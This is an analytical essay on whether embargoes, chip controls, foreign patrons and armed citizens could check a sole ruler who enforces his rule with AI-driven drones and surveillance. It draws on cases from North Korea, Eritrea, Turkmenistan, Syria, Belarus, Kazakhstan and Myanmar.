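To disable a force from abroad, a government would need chips that stop working without its permission. One version is geofencing, which limits what a chip does outside set boundaries. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) discusses another, in which a chip would need a licence that a regulator renews from time to time. An embargo could then shut down hardware the ruler had already bought. But thieves who stole the regulator's keys could shut down hospitals and banks, and customers who feared this would buy elsewhere. Nvidia opposes kill switches of any kind. The Chip Security Act states that it must not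 be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, also titled *The Chip Security Act*, goes too far in claiming that the bill forbids them, when it only declines to require them.

Even if Congress mandated such chips tomorrow, the millions already sold would not have the feature. A ruler could buy those second-hand.

### Switching off a service

Cutting off a hosted model is much faster. When Anthropic shut off its two most advanced models after Washington's order in June, no customer had a reserve to draw on. In the formula, the fleet falls to zero on the first day.

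A ruler might own 2,000 chips and run a downloaded model on them. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and he could replace none, he would still have about 1,550 after five years.

A government that could switch off the service could also choose when to do it. An interruption of a few days would matter little in a quiet year, but it might matter a great deal if crowds were marching on the palace and the ruler's cameras could no longer direct his drones. The government might even keep the threat secret until then, leaving the ruler less time to prepare.

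Washington could hardly stop a ruler from keeping an open-weight model as a backup. Such models are not subject to export controls, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, according to Vision of Humanity. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models, but no law could remove the copies already on a ruler's own computers. He would need to test the backup before an uprising, since software built around one model often behaves differently with another. He could also follow the example of the V2U and put enough intelligence in each machine that it needs no remote service.

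Rented computing power falls between a hosted service and owned hardware. The chips stay abroad, so a foreign government can cut the customer off without finding or seizing them. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates rented compute could supply a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued at CNAS that America should rent chips to China rather than sell them. The same reasoning applies to a ruler, since his supplier can cut off chips he rents but, after a sale, can only refuse to send more.

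If Washington blocks restricted countries from renting compute, it denies them its use today, but it also gives up the power to cut them off later and encourages them to acquire their own chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence under the November rule, which gives the customers ample time to look for other sources.

Governments learn from threats to cut off their supplies. Lohn (2026) told a commission of the US Congress in April that China's leaders have promoted domestic chips despite the resulting shortages, and may fear relying on foreign technology that someone could cut off in a crisis. A sole ruler might reason the same way and accept worse AI if nobody else could switch it off. If he did, the threat would at least have made his force less capable.

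### One willing seller

An embargo works only if every important supplier takes part. In the invented example with losses of 30 per cent a year, the ruler needs 12,000 new machines annually to maintain his force of 40,000. He builds 3,000, so one exporter willing to sell him 9,000 a year would defeat the embargo. With losses of 10 per cent, he would need to import only 1,000.

These are small numbers for a manufacturing country. Ukraine produced nearly five million drones in 2025. Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000 humanoid robots that year. AI-powered robots still fail most everyday tasks, but the factories to build them exist. Smuggling in fewer machines would only delay the shortage. If the ruler could smuggle in 3,000 a year while losing 30 per cent of his force annually, the shortage would come after about 4.6 years instead of 3.7.

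China is the most important seller of motors and magnets. Russia's experience suggests that if Beijing sold to the ruler, a Western embargo would raise his costs but not ground his drones. If Beijing refused, he would struggle to find enough magnets anywhere else. China has tightened its export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025, so it has the means to restrict such a ruler. But a government that supplies an army at war may not care how another government polices its cities. China could also discourage Western governments from acting against a ruler it favoured, because about 1,900 American weapons systems contain components that depend on minerals China controls.

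Advanced chips are the one input for which the United States and its allies might still enforce an embargo without China's help. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Chinese buyers also want all the chips Huawei can make. But a few thousand chips would be a small part of its output, and Beijing could spare them for a ruler it valued. American pressure would have to reach the factories that supply Huawei as well as the ruler's own orders, and Huawei has found ways round such pressure before, allegedly obtaining more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

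## What do long-isolated one-man regimes show about the limits of outside pressure?

No ruler has yet had to keep an automated force running under an embargo, so the closest available evidence comes from a few rulers who have held power for decades with little trade and few allies. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Isaias Afwerki has ruled Eritrea since it became independent in 1993, and Turkmenistan has had three presidents since 1991, two of them father and son. Other governments did much to isolate North Korea, although its rulers contributed. Turkmenistan's rulers chose isolation, while Eritrea's isolation is partly chosen and partly a punishment.

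### North Korea

For its first four decades North Korea relied on the Soviet Union and China, which sold it oil and machinery below market prices and seldom pressed for payment. In 1991 Moscow began to demand hard currency, and by 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their late-1980s level. North Korean farms needed fertiliser and electric irrigation pumps, and both depended on imported fuel. Harvests were shrinking even before the floods of 1995. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that the famine killed between 600,000 and one million people, or 3 to 5 per cent of the population.

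The regime fed the army and the capital first. Elsewhere rations ran out, and officials mostly tolerated the illegal markets where people found food. In 1995 the leadership broke up an army corps in the hungry north-east, reportedly after discovering a coup plot.

North Korea also took aid from its enemies. The United States gave it more than $1 billion between 1995 and 2008, mostly in food and fuel. Haggard and Noland found that the government bought less food abroad as aid arrived, which saved foreign currency for other uses. The famine shows how much suffering among its people the regime could survive, but foreign aid was covering part of its costs.

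The UN's first sanctions on North Korea, in 2006, covered mainly weapons and luxury goods. In 2016 and 2017 the Security Council also banned the country's main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, capped its oil imports and told other governments to send its workers home. Legal exports have not recovered. They fell from $1.77 billion in 2017 and were still only $469 million in 2025, their highest level since, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026), which cites KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency.

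Kim Jong Un then cut the country off more thoroughly than the Security Council had when he closed the borders against Covid in January 2020. Trade with China fell to about $318 million in 2021, 7 per cent of the $4.36 billion that La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le commerce entre la Chine et la Corée du Nord* (2026) gives for 2017. The regime kept control through more than three years of nearly closed borders. China probably kept sending crude oil by pipeline, and its customs office leaves that oil out of the published figures.

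Trade has since come back, reaching $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, 17.9 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. At that pace the year's total will be about $3 billion, more than before the pandemic but about 30 per cent below 2017. China supplied nearly $2 billion of the goods, according to The Straits Times' *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). Recent visitors told its reporters that Chinese smartphones and cars are everywhere in Pyongyang, although the Security Council banned sales of vehicles and electrical equipment to North Korea in 2017.

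Even North Korea's legal exports depend on imports. *북한 대중 교역* (Ham, 2026), a breakdown of Chinese customs data for Voice of America's Korean service, lists about $120 million in North Korean imports of human hair and related products this year and about $160 million in exports of wigs and related products. Wigs are apparently the country's largest legal export to China, and if the imported hair went into those wigs, the trade earned only about $40 million after paying for the hair.

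KOTRA's totals differ from those of Chinese customs, but both show North Korea buying far more than it sells. KOTRA put the 2025 deficit at $2.19 billion. Some of the money to cover it must come from business that neither agency counts.

Theft is one such business. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* that North Korean hackers have stolen $12.8 billion since 2017, $7.4 billion of it this year. Most of this year's total came from a late-October attack on the exchange Binance, when about $6.36 billion left its wallets, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blames North Korea. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, dismissed the accusation as absurd, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026).

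Issuers of some of the stolen coins and the council that oversees one of the networks froze nearly $2.7 billion of what the thieves took. TRM Labs found that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer to freeze them. That is more than the entire 2025 trade deficit, though laundering will reduce it.

The income is also irregular. North Korean hackers took about $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025 but only $643 million in the first half of 2026, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). Even so, a UN panel estimated in 2024 that illicit cyber activity paid for about 40 per cent of the country's weapons programmes (XYZ.pl, *Korea Płn. przejęła dwie trzecie skradzionych kryptowalut*, 2026).

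Russia's war in Ukraine gave Kim another source of support. In June 2024 he and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty in which each country promised military help if anyone invaded the other, and North Korean troops went to Russia that October. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank, estimates that Kim had sent 21,000 soldiers by the end of 2025 and that 6,000 of them had become casualties, according to Sokolin (2026) in *North Korea has earned up to $14.4B from military deals with Russia*. Sokolin also cites researchers who traced 112 voyages by four Russian ships, carrying 8 to 11 million artillery shells.

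The INSS estimated that the shells and soldiers North Korea provided to Russia up to the end of 2025 were worth between $7.7 billion and $14.4 billion. It could confirm only $580 million to $1.5 billion in fuel, weapons and food sent in return. It thinks the rest may have come, or may still come, as military technology, precision components and materials, according to The Korea Herald's *North Korea earns billions from Russia through troops, arms*. The institute has ties to South Korea's intelligence service, and nobody outside the Russian and North Korean governments knows the terms.

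The Bank of Korea estimates that North Korea's economy grew by more than 3 per cent in each of the last three years. Park (2026) reports in *NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says* that Lim Soo-ho of the INSS calls the growth a war windfall and expects the arms factories to become useless if Russia stops ordering. The growth has hurt ordinary people, with the price of rice in private markets rising about sevenfold between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. This hardship does not appear to endanger Kim's government.

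Outside pressure did change how North Korea makes money. It sells less coal and cloth, and more of its income comes from theft and from supplying shells and soldiers. It still depends on foreigners, but sanctions are bad at stopping several of its current sources of income.

### Eritrea

Eritrea has never held a national election, and Isaias has never put its 1997 constitution into effect. He kept the country mobilised after the 1998–2000 border war with Ethiopia. National service is officially 18 months but in practice has no fixed end, and conscripts build roads and staff ministries as well as serving in the army. In 2005 Isaias told the American aid agency to leave.

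The UN added to his isolation in December 2009, when it accused Eritrea of arming Somali insurgents, imposed an arms embargo, and provided for travel bans and asset freezes on officials it might name. The Bisha mine, which produces gold, copper and zinc, still opened in 2011. A Canadian company ran it until a Chinese one took over in 2018, and the Eritrean state owns 40 per cent. Eritreans abroad also pay the state a 2 per cent tax on their income, often because they need papers from an embassy. From 2015 the United Arab Emirates used the port of Assab as a base for its war in Yemen. Money from these sources helped pay for the food, fuel and machinery that Eritrea has to import.

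The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Eritrea in November 2018, after the country made peace with Ethiopia. By then UN monitors had gone several years without finding evidence that Eritrea was still arming the Somali insurgents, so the sanctions may have achieved their stated aim. But they did not weaken Isaias's control of the country, and his conscripts were still serving indefinitely.

The greatest visible threat to Eritrea's president, Isaias Afwerki, came from his own soldiers. In January 2013 about a hundred of them seized the information ministry and had a television announcer demand the release of political prisoners. Other units didn't join them, and the mutiny was over within a day. Many more people have left the country, and about half a million Eritreans live abroad as refugees. Nobody has properly counted the population, but it is probably between three and six million.

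### Turkmenistan

Turkmenistan faces no UN sanctions. In 1995 the General Assembly recognised it as permanently neutral, and its first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, used this neutrality to justify avoiding almost everyone. The government issues few visas, blocks much of the internet and often stops its own citizens from boarding flights. The country still imports machinery, medicine and some of its food, and French and Turkish companies built much of its marble capital.

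Natural gas pays for Turkmenistan's one-man regime, so the country has depended on whoever controls the pipelines. In 1997 a dispute with Russia, which then controlled nearly every export route, stopped most gas exports, and the economy shrank by about 11 per cent. President Niyazov stayed in power. Russia cut its purchases again in 2009, but a pipeline to China opened that December. By 2022 China was paying around $10 billion a year for Turkmen gas.

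The regime has also survived its founder, and no foreign government played much part in the arrests and successions that followed. When Niyazov died in December 2006, the constitution made the speaker of parliament acting president, but the authorities arrested him, and the head of the presidential guard reportedly helped install the health minister, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow. Within a year Berdimuhamedow had imprisoned the guard commander. He passed the presidency to his son in 2022.

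### How unusual are the survivors?

All three countries are on the list because their regimes lasted, so they can't show how likely such a regime is to last. Estimating that requires including regimes that fell. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They treat a regime as the set of rules about who can lead, so one regime may outlast several leaders. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military and personalist regimes was only eight.

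If half of the surviving personalist regimes fell every eight years, about 6 per cent would last 33 years, as Eritrea's has. The data set contains 100 personalist regimes, according to *all_gwf_periods*, the documentation for one version of it. So, given enough time, we should expect about six to last that long by luck, even if isolation made no difference. This assumes a constant risk of collapse, which is crude because regimes that survive their early years are usually sturdier than the rest.

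At the same rate, only about one regime in 900 would last 78 years, as North Korea's has, so luck is a poor explanation for its survival. *North Korean autocracy in comparative perspective* calls it the oldest surviving dictatorship outside the monarchies and notes that durable dictatorships usually have a dominant party behind them. North Korea has the Workers' Party, although Kim Il-sung, Kim Jong Un's grandfather, gained personal control over the army and the security services. The regime may therefore have lasted partly because of its party, an organisation that a sole ruler served by machines would not have.

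Gaddafi would have been an obvious choice for this list in 2010. He had ruled Libya since 1969 and had spent most of the 1990s under UN sanctions. Geddes and her colleagues classify his regime as personalist, along with Ali Abdullah Saleh's in Yemen. Both men were still in power when the researchers' data end, but had lost it by early 2012.

Other isolated rulers fell too. Albania's communists broke with the Soviet Union and then with China, and their constitution banned foreign loans, but they lost power after 47 years. Idi Amin's regime in Uganda, which the data set also counts as personalist, had lost most of its Western backers when the Tanzanian army drove him out in 1979. He had ruled for eight years, the median length.

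Amin's fall was unusual because a foreign army brought it about. Of the 280 regimes, 223 had ended by the close of 2010. Coups ended 77 of them, popular uprisings 38 and insurgents 17, and another 59 ended in elections. The other 32, or about 14 per cent, ended in all other ways, including foreign invasion and rule changes made by the rulers themselves. Geddes and colleagues also found that some form of coercion ended more than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell, but the people who removed their leaders usually came from inside the country.

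The data record how each regime ended but not why, so a coup that followed years of sanctions is counted only as a coup. Escribà-Folch and Wright's finding that sanctions shorten personalist rulers' time in power suggests that sanctions contributed to some of these coups. The record supports the narrower claim that outside hostility has rarely ended such rule unless someone inside the country also acted to remove the ruler. Automated force would replace many of the people who have done so.

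None of these cases shows that a ruler can survive total isolation, because no regime has been totally isolated. Even Albania kept selling chrome abroad. North Korea came closest in 2021, but it still had its hackers, its stockpiles and probably Chinese oil. A test would have to cut off all of these for years, and China has never been willing to do that.

### What an automated state would need less, and what it would need more

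All three regimes relied on large human security services, borders that people could not freely cross, and at least one foreign customer.

A ruler who relied on automated force would save the most money on his security services. North Korea, a country of about 26 million people, has well over a million under arms. In *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind describe how the Kims kept their officers and officials loyal with housing, food and imported luxuries, and set rival agencies to watch one another. A ruler with machines could drop most of these rewards and checks, and he would have no disloyal army corps to break up and no guard commander who could choose his successor.

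A ruler who relied on machines might not need closed borders either. North Korea and Eritrea stop people leaving partly because they need their labour and military service. If machines did that work, he could let discontented people go, and might even prefer that they left. He would still want to control who and what came in, particularly anyone who could tamper with his systems.

Foreign customers are harder to replace. Much of what North Korea sells depends on its people's labour. Its soldiers fight for Russia, its labourers work abroad, and its wig-makers turn Chinese hair into exports. A ruler who had dismissed his army would have no troops to rent out, though he could sell gas, as Turkmenistan does, or gold, as Eritrea does. He might also steal, if AI could find flaws in an exchange's software as Kim's hackers do. Their thefts in 2026 would pay many times over for the $90 million of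 foreign parts in the earlier payroll example.

Electricity would be a smaller obstacle than North Korea's frequent power cuts suggest. The country generates about 25 terawatt-hours a year, which is only around 4 per cent of South Korea's output but still averages nearly 3,000 megawatts. The 2,000 chips that could analyse video from 100,000 cameras would draw about 3 megawatts, including their servers and cooling. If 40,000 robots each drew half a kilowatt, an invented figure, they would add 20 megawatts. A ruler could give the machines priority over homes, as North Korea already does with its favoured factories, and keep backup generators for power cuts.

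Two of the three regimes would be seriously short of engineers if they tried to rule through machines. Niyazov shortened schooling and refused to recognise foreign degrees. Isaias closed Eritrea's only university in 2006 and replaced it with scattered colleges, and many of the graduates have since fled. Neither man needed many engineers to stay in power, and educated people were a possible source of trouble. North Korea trained engineers and kept them, which is how it got missiles and hackers. A ruler who wanted machines to enforce his rule would have to do the same, or rely on AI good enough to replace the engineers.

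Electronics would be harder still, because none of the three could make the chips, motors and batteries that an automated force uses up. The North Korean famine is a better guide here than the years of sanctions that followed. Farming there depended on fuel from a few foreign suppliers, and it broke down within a few years of losing the main one. The regime survived because it still had some food to give its soldiers. A ruler who relied on automated force and lost his supplier would have no way to maintain his machines once the spares ran out, because his country would not produce even a small number of chips.

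## When do foreign states keep such a ruler in power?

The rulers of North Korea, Eritrea and Turkmenistan relied on foreign customers but mostly found their enforcers at home. Some foreign governments also supply the enforcers a ruler lacks, as Russia has done or offered to do in Syria, Belarus and Kazakhstan since 2015.

### Syria

In July 2015, four years into Syria's civil war, President Bashar al-Assad admitted in a televised speech that his army was short of men and had to abandon some areas to hold more important ones. By common estimates, deaths, desertion and draft-dodging had cut the army to roughly half its pre-war size. Assad controlled perhaps a fifth of the country's territory.

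Foreign forces reinforced Bashar al-Assad's army in Syria. Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms and funds, had been fighting for him openly since 2013 and kept several thousand men in the country. Iran sent officers and recruited Shia militiamen from Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Russia began air strikes on 30 September 2015. Its aircraft bombed rebel positions while Syrian troops and the Iranian-backed militias advanced on the ground, and together they retook Aleppo in December 2016.

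Assad's foreign backers recovered most of his territory but never gave him an army that could hold it alone. By late 2024 Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders. Rebels attacked towards Aleppo on 27 November and took the city within days. Assad raised soldiers' pay by half on 4 December, and on 8 December he fled to Moscow. Vladimir Putin later claimed that 350 rebels had entered Aleppo while 30,000 government and allied troops left without a fight. Putin had an interest in blaming the Syrians, but much of the army did fall apart once its soldiers concluded that nobody was coming to help.

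### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80 per cent of the vote in Belarus's presidential election of 9 August 2020. More than 100,000 people were still marching in Minsk on the fifth weekend of protests, according to China Daily's *Putin approves US$1.5b loan after meeting Belarus leader* (2020). Workers went on strike, and Russia sent journalists to replace staff who had walked out of state television.

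Putin announced in late August that he had formed a police reserve for Belarus at Lukashenko's request, but it never crossed the border. On 14 September he approved a $1.5 billion loan and agreed to stand the reserve down, SBS reported in *Russia pledges $1.5 billion loan to Belarus leader Alexander Lukashenko*. Lukashenko's own police had kept obeying him, and the offer of Russian replacements gave them one more reason to expect him to win.

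Russia got something in return for its help. Early in the protests, *A friend in need. Russia on the protests in Belarus* (2020), an analysis from the Warsaw research institute OSW, judged that Moscow had expected Lukashenko to crush them himself, which would bring Western sanctions and make him more dependent on Russia. In February 2022 he let Russian troops invade Ukraine from Belarus.

Kazakhstan needed even less help. Protests over a doubling of fuel prices began on 2 January 2022. Within days they had turned violent in Almaty, the largest city, and overwhelmed the security agencies. On 5 January President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev appealed to the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led alliance of six former Soviet states, and its troops arrived the next day. Tokayev said in Interfax's *Over 2,000 CSTO peacekeepers, 250 pieces of hardware deployed in Kazakhstan* (2022)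 that the force had 2,030 troops and 250 pieces of hardware, and guarded airports and military depots. The last troops left by 19 January, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-Led Peacekeeping Force Completes Pullout From Unrest-Hit Kazakhstan* (2022), which put the death toll from the unrest at over 200.

The alliance sent about one soldier for every 9,000 Kazakhs. The minimum in the American counterinsurgency manual would have been about 380,000 troops. The alliance's secretary-general said his troops never clashed with the "militants", so Kazakh forces did the fighting, under Tokayev's order to shoot without warning. Libman and Davidzon (2023), in *Military Intervention as a Spectacle?*, conclude that the deployment mattered more as a symbol than as a military force. They argue that the Kazakh leadership accepted it for that reason, and that China's influence in Central Asia gave credibility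 to Russia's promise to keep the mission symbolic.

A symbolic show of support can work because officers deciding whether to obey want to end up on the winning side, so they have to guess what other officers will do. Tokayev doubted his own officers. On the day he appealed for help, he dismissed the head of his security service, whom the authorities then arrested for treason. Russian paratroopers at the airport were a sign to everyone still wavering that the president would probably survive.

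A gesture like this would have no effect on machines, because their obedience doesn't depend on guesses about who will win. A patron helping a ruler who relies on them would have to send something useful, such as more drones or engineers to maintain them.

### Exports of surveillance systems and drones

Foreign companies already sell rulers some of what an automated force would need. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals made from 2008 to 2021 for facial recognition and similar systems. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Chinese sales, unlike American ones, leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies. These governments were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, but not in the years just before, so the unrest probably prompted the purchases.

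It is less clear whether the purchases kept any ruler in power. Only one of the 21 non-democratic countries that bought the most from China during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. A difference of four countries could easily be due to chance. Beraja and colleagues suggest that rulers who were already increasing their control bought the cameras as part of the same effort, and they found a similar rise in purchases of Chinese arms.

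*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) gives better evidence of cause and effect than earlier work, though its data are older. It covers 153 projects by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, and uses similar countries without such projects to estimate how each recipient would have developed otherwise. In autocracies, the projects increased internet filtering, shutdowns and monitoring of social media by 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. They increased arrests for online posts by about 10 per cent of that gap. The projects had no clear effect in democracies.

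After controlling for population, income and Chinese aid, the study found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it appears to, because most of Huawei's projects were general telecoms equipment, while Beraja and colleagues counted surveillance deals. The measures of repression come from expert ratings, and the study does not establish whether the technology prevents protests or coups.

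African governments have continued to buy Chinese surveillance technology. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes an Institute of Development Studies report that puts spending at more than $2 billion across 11 countries, including over $470 million by Nigeria. ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, quotes the report's statement that the loans for these systems are conditional on buying Chinese technology. Africa Command has an interest in the subject, but the quotation matches what other researchers have found about Chinese lending.

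Armed drones have spread in a similar way. China sold them to Gulf monarchies and Egypt when Washington was reluctant to, and Turkey has since become the leading exporter. Its Bayraktar TB2 has gone to more than thirty countries, including Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military juntas. In Ethiopia, drones from the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Iran helped Abiy Ahmed's government in late 2021, when Tigrayan rebels came within about 200 kilometres of the capital before having to retreat.

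These drones are not an automated force. A TB2 needs a crew on the ground and is far better at hitting a column of vehicles than at policing a city. Ethiopia also had a large army to follow up the strikes. Still, the sales show that an embattled government can find several willing sellers within months.

### Why patrons help

The most obvious motive for keeping such a ruler in power is a military base. In 2017 Assad gave Russia the use of the port of Tartus for 49 years. A ruler can also trade resources for protection. After Russia's Wagner mercenaries began guarding the president of the Central African Republic in 2018, companies linked to Wagner obtained gold and diamond licences there. Surveillance exports also give China a continuing market, because a government that has bought one company's cameras and command centre usually returns to it for repairs and upgrades.

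Some foreign states keep a ruler in power because they fear disorder. France bombed a rebel column in Chad in 2019 at the request of Idriss Déby, whose army it relied on against jihadists in the region. Others act because they fear that a rival will benefit from the ruler's fall. Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 troops to Bahrain in March 2011, partly because it thought Iran would gain if the protesters won. Anisin (2026) similarly argues that a central reason for the CSTO to intervene is the prospect of a new government outside Moscow's influence.

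Fear of disorder alone may not be enough to make a foreign state intervene. In June 2010 ethnic violence in southern Kyrgyzstan killed more than 400 people, and the interim government asked Russia for troops. Russia declined, and the CSTO, the military alliance it leads, sent none. The interim government had come to power in an uprising two months earlier, so Russia had no established client to protect.

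Democracies have such motives as well, as Washington's acceptance of Maduro's deputy shows.

### Why opponents are slower

A patron can decide alone to keep a ruler in power, but the governments that want him gone often have to agree with one another first. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten governments would each gain $2 billion from his removal, and that removing him would cost $8 billion. Any one of them acting alone would lose $6 billion, but if all ten shared the cost equally, each would come out $1.2 billion ahead. A government that stayed out while the other nine paid would gain the full $2 billion, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act. A patron whose naval base is worth $5 billion to it would spend $1.5 billion to keep the ruler in place.

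In Belarus, Russia moved faster to support Lukashenko than the European Union did to sanction his government. Russia had a police reserve ready within three weeks of the election and a loan approved within five. EU sanctions needed the agreement of all 27 members, and Cyprus held out because it also wanted measures against Turkey. The EU sanctioned 40 Belarusian officials on 2 October, nearly eight weeks after the election, and added Lukashenko himself only in November.

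Governments do act against foreign rulers when they have enough at stake. Tanzania drove out Idi Amin after he invaded it. A sole ruler who stayed inside his own borders would not give any neighbour as strong a reason to act. Automation would also help him, because fewer deserters and conscripts would flee abroad and burden other countries.

### When the help consists of machines

Automated force would make it cheaper for a patron to keep a ruler in power. In the earlier payroll example, a ruler paid $150 million a year to run his automated force, and Putin's loan to Lukashenko would cover ten years of that. The patron would also lose fewer people. Hezbollah lost well over a thousand people in the Syrian war, and its supporters in Lebanon attended their funerals. A patron that lost only drones would face much less pressure at home to stop.

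The help could also be harder to see. Reporters could film Russian transport planes landing in Almaty, but spare parts can travel as ordinary freight and operators can work from another country. Secrecy is already common in this trade. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* reports that Huawei's contract for a surveillance system in Mauritius required the police and the national telecoms company to cite confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it. Other governments would find it harder to punish a patron whose role they could not prove.

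Foreign patrons of a ruler with human forces often have less control over him than they would like. Russia wanted Assad to make peace with Turkey in 2023 and 2024, but he refused to meet Turkey's president unless Turkish troops first left Syria. He could refuse because Russia's only strong threat was to abandon him, and it would probably have lost its bases in Syria if it had.

A patron that could switch off a ruler's systems remotely could make smaller and more believable threats, since it could restore the systems when he gave way. The United States did something similar to Ukraine, a democracy at war, in March 2025. It suspended military aid and intelligence sharing, then resumed both about a week later when Kyiv accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Kyiv had other reasons to accept, but a supplier of automated force could also cut off support quickly and restore it easily.

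A foreign supplier could also replace the ruler. In December 1979 Soviet forces stormed the palace of the Afghan president, Hafizullah Amin, and killed him. He had asked Moscow for troops, and a battalion sent to Kabul to guard him took part in the attack. Moscow then needed tens of thousands of soldiers to support his successor, because much of the Afghan army deserted. A supplier with access to the controls of an automated force could transfer them to someone else and keep the force intact.

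A ruler can protect himself against losing a supplier by buying from several who don't trust one another. If he needs 40,000 machines and wants to keep that many after losing any one of n equal suppliers, he must own 40,000 × n/(n − 1), which is 80,000 with two suppliers and 60,000 with three. But a supplier might refuse to connect its software to a competitor's. The ruler would also have to be sure the suppliers would not act together. Assad's two main patrons both failed him in the same fortnight.

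There is no public proof that today's exporters of cameras and drones can shut down what they have sold, but they would be able to shut down systems that relied on AI models they hosted. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, already describes African governments as leasing out their sovereignty when they use Huawei's systems.

In most countries, then, a ruler could stop depending on his own people only by depending on a foreign supplier. The supplier could restrain him, but it might care only about keeping its military base or its contracts. Lukashenko's dependence on Moscow has affected his foreign policy far more than his treatment of prisoners.

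## Could citizens or insurgents with AI and drones check an automated state?

A ruler's subjects have a strong motive to resist mistreatment, one that a foreign supplier may lack and foreign governments often lack. They are also already in the country, but they may not have the means. A ruler with enough machines could ignore strikes and would not need his subjects as soldiers, so they would have to fight the machines, or at least do enough damage to make him bargain.

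### Riflemen and voters

Many historians and sociologists have linked the political rights of ordinary people to their usefulness in war. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the idea. The armoured horsemen who once dominated war needed costly equipment and long training, which suited aristocracies. Gunpowder made large numbers of men more valuable, and knights could no longer be sure of putting down a peasant revolt or stopping Napoleon's conscripts. A government that wanted millions of willing soldiers had to offer them something in return. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote" after their country introduced general conscription in 1901, and by 1909 parliament had extended the vote to most men.

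The post suggests that AI could undo this, because governments might produce weapons without popular support, robot soldiers might follow orders that people would refuse, and finding dissenters might become cheap. It offers no data, and it mentions rival explanations for the spread of democracy, such as people's willingness to pay higher taxes to a state they regard as their own.

The historical link between infantry warfare and democracy is loose. One commenter under the post notes that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, and asks why democracies did not follow. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They found that armies grew very large in the nineteenth century, once railways could move and feed them. This partly answers the question,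 because the timing fits the spread of voting rights much better. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union raised some of the largest armies in history and gave their soldiers no say in government. A ruler who needs soldiers has a reason to bargain with his people, but he can also frighten them into serving.

Another commenter thinks that skill matters more than numbers, and that ordinary people gain political weight when the best fighters are a large, trained class that can organise, like the heavy infantry of Athens. The public's future influence would then depend on whether the decisive fighter is a young engineer with a small drone or an executive with a multibillion-dollar AI model.

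### Rebels with farm drones

Cheap drones have given people with engineering skills a chance against stronger forces. Events involving drone strikes rose from 364 worldwide in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. Ukraine, which built nearly five million drones that year, has used them to hold off a much larger army. But Ukraine is a state with tax revenue, factories, conscription and rich allies. People rising against their own government would start with none of these, so Myanmar is a closer comparison.

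Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Many young people then formed armed groups, known as People's Defence Forces, and allied with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*, describes how the new groups, desperately short of guns and ammunition, bought Chinese agricultural drones online, brought them over the Thai and Chinese borders and used them to drop mortar rounds. *The war from the sky* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, counts more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups up to mid-2025. The true number of strikes is higher, because ACLED treats all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event and leaves out those during battles.

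In October 2023 three ethnic armies in Myanmar began an offensive called Operation 1027, in which they probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones. They overran fortified bases that the military had held for decades, and other groups followed their example. By the end of 2024 the resistance had seized over 40 per cent of the country, and the military had stable control of only about a fifth.

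The rebels' drones worked partly by frightening soldiers. ACLED learned from interviews that rebels who had run out of ammunition flew unarmed drones over bunkers to wear down the men inside. Soldiers also often deserted when the fighting reached them. Unarmed drones wouldn't have the same effect on robots, which can't be frightened.

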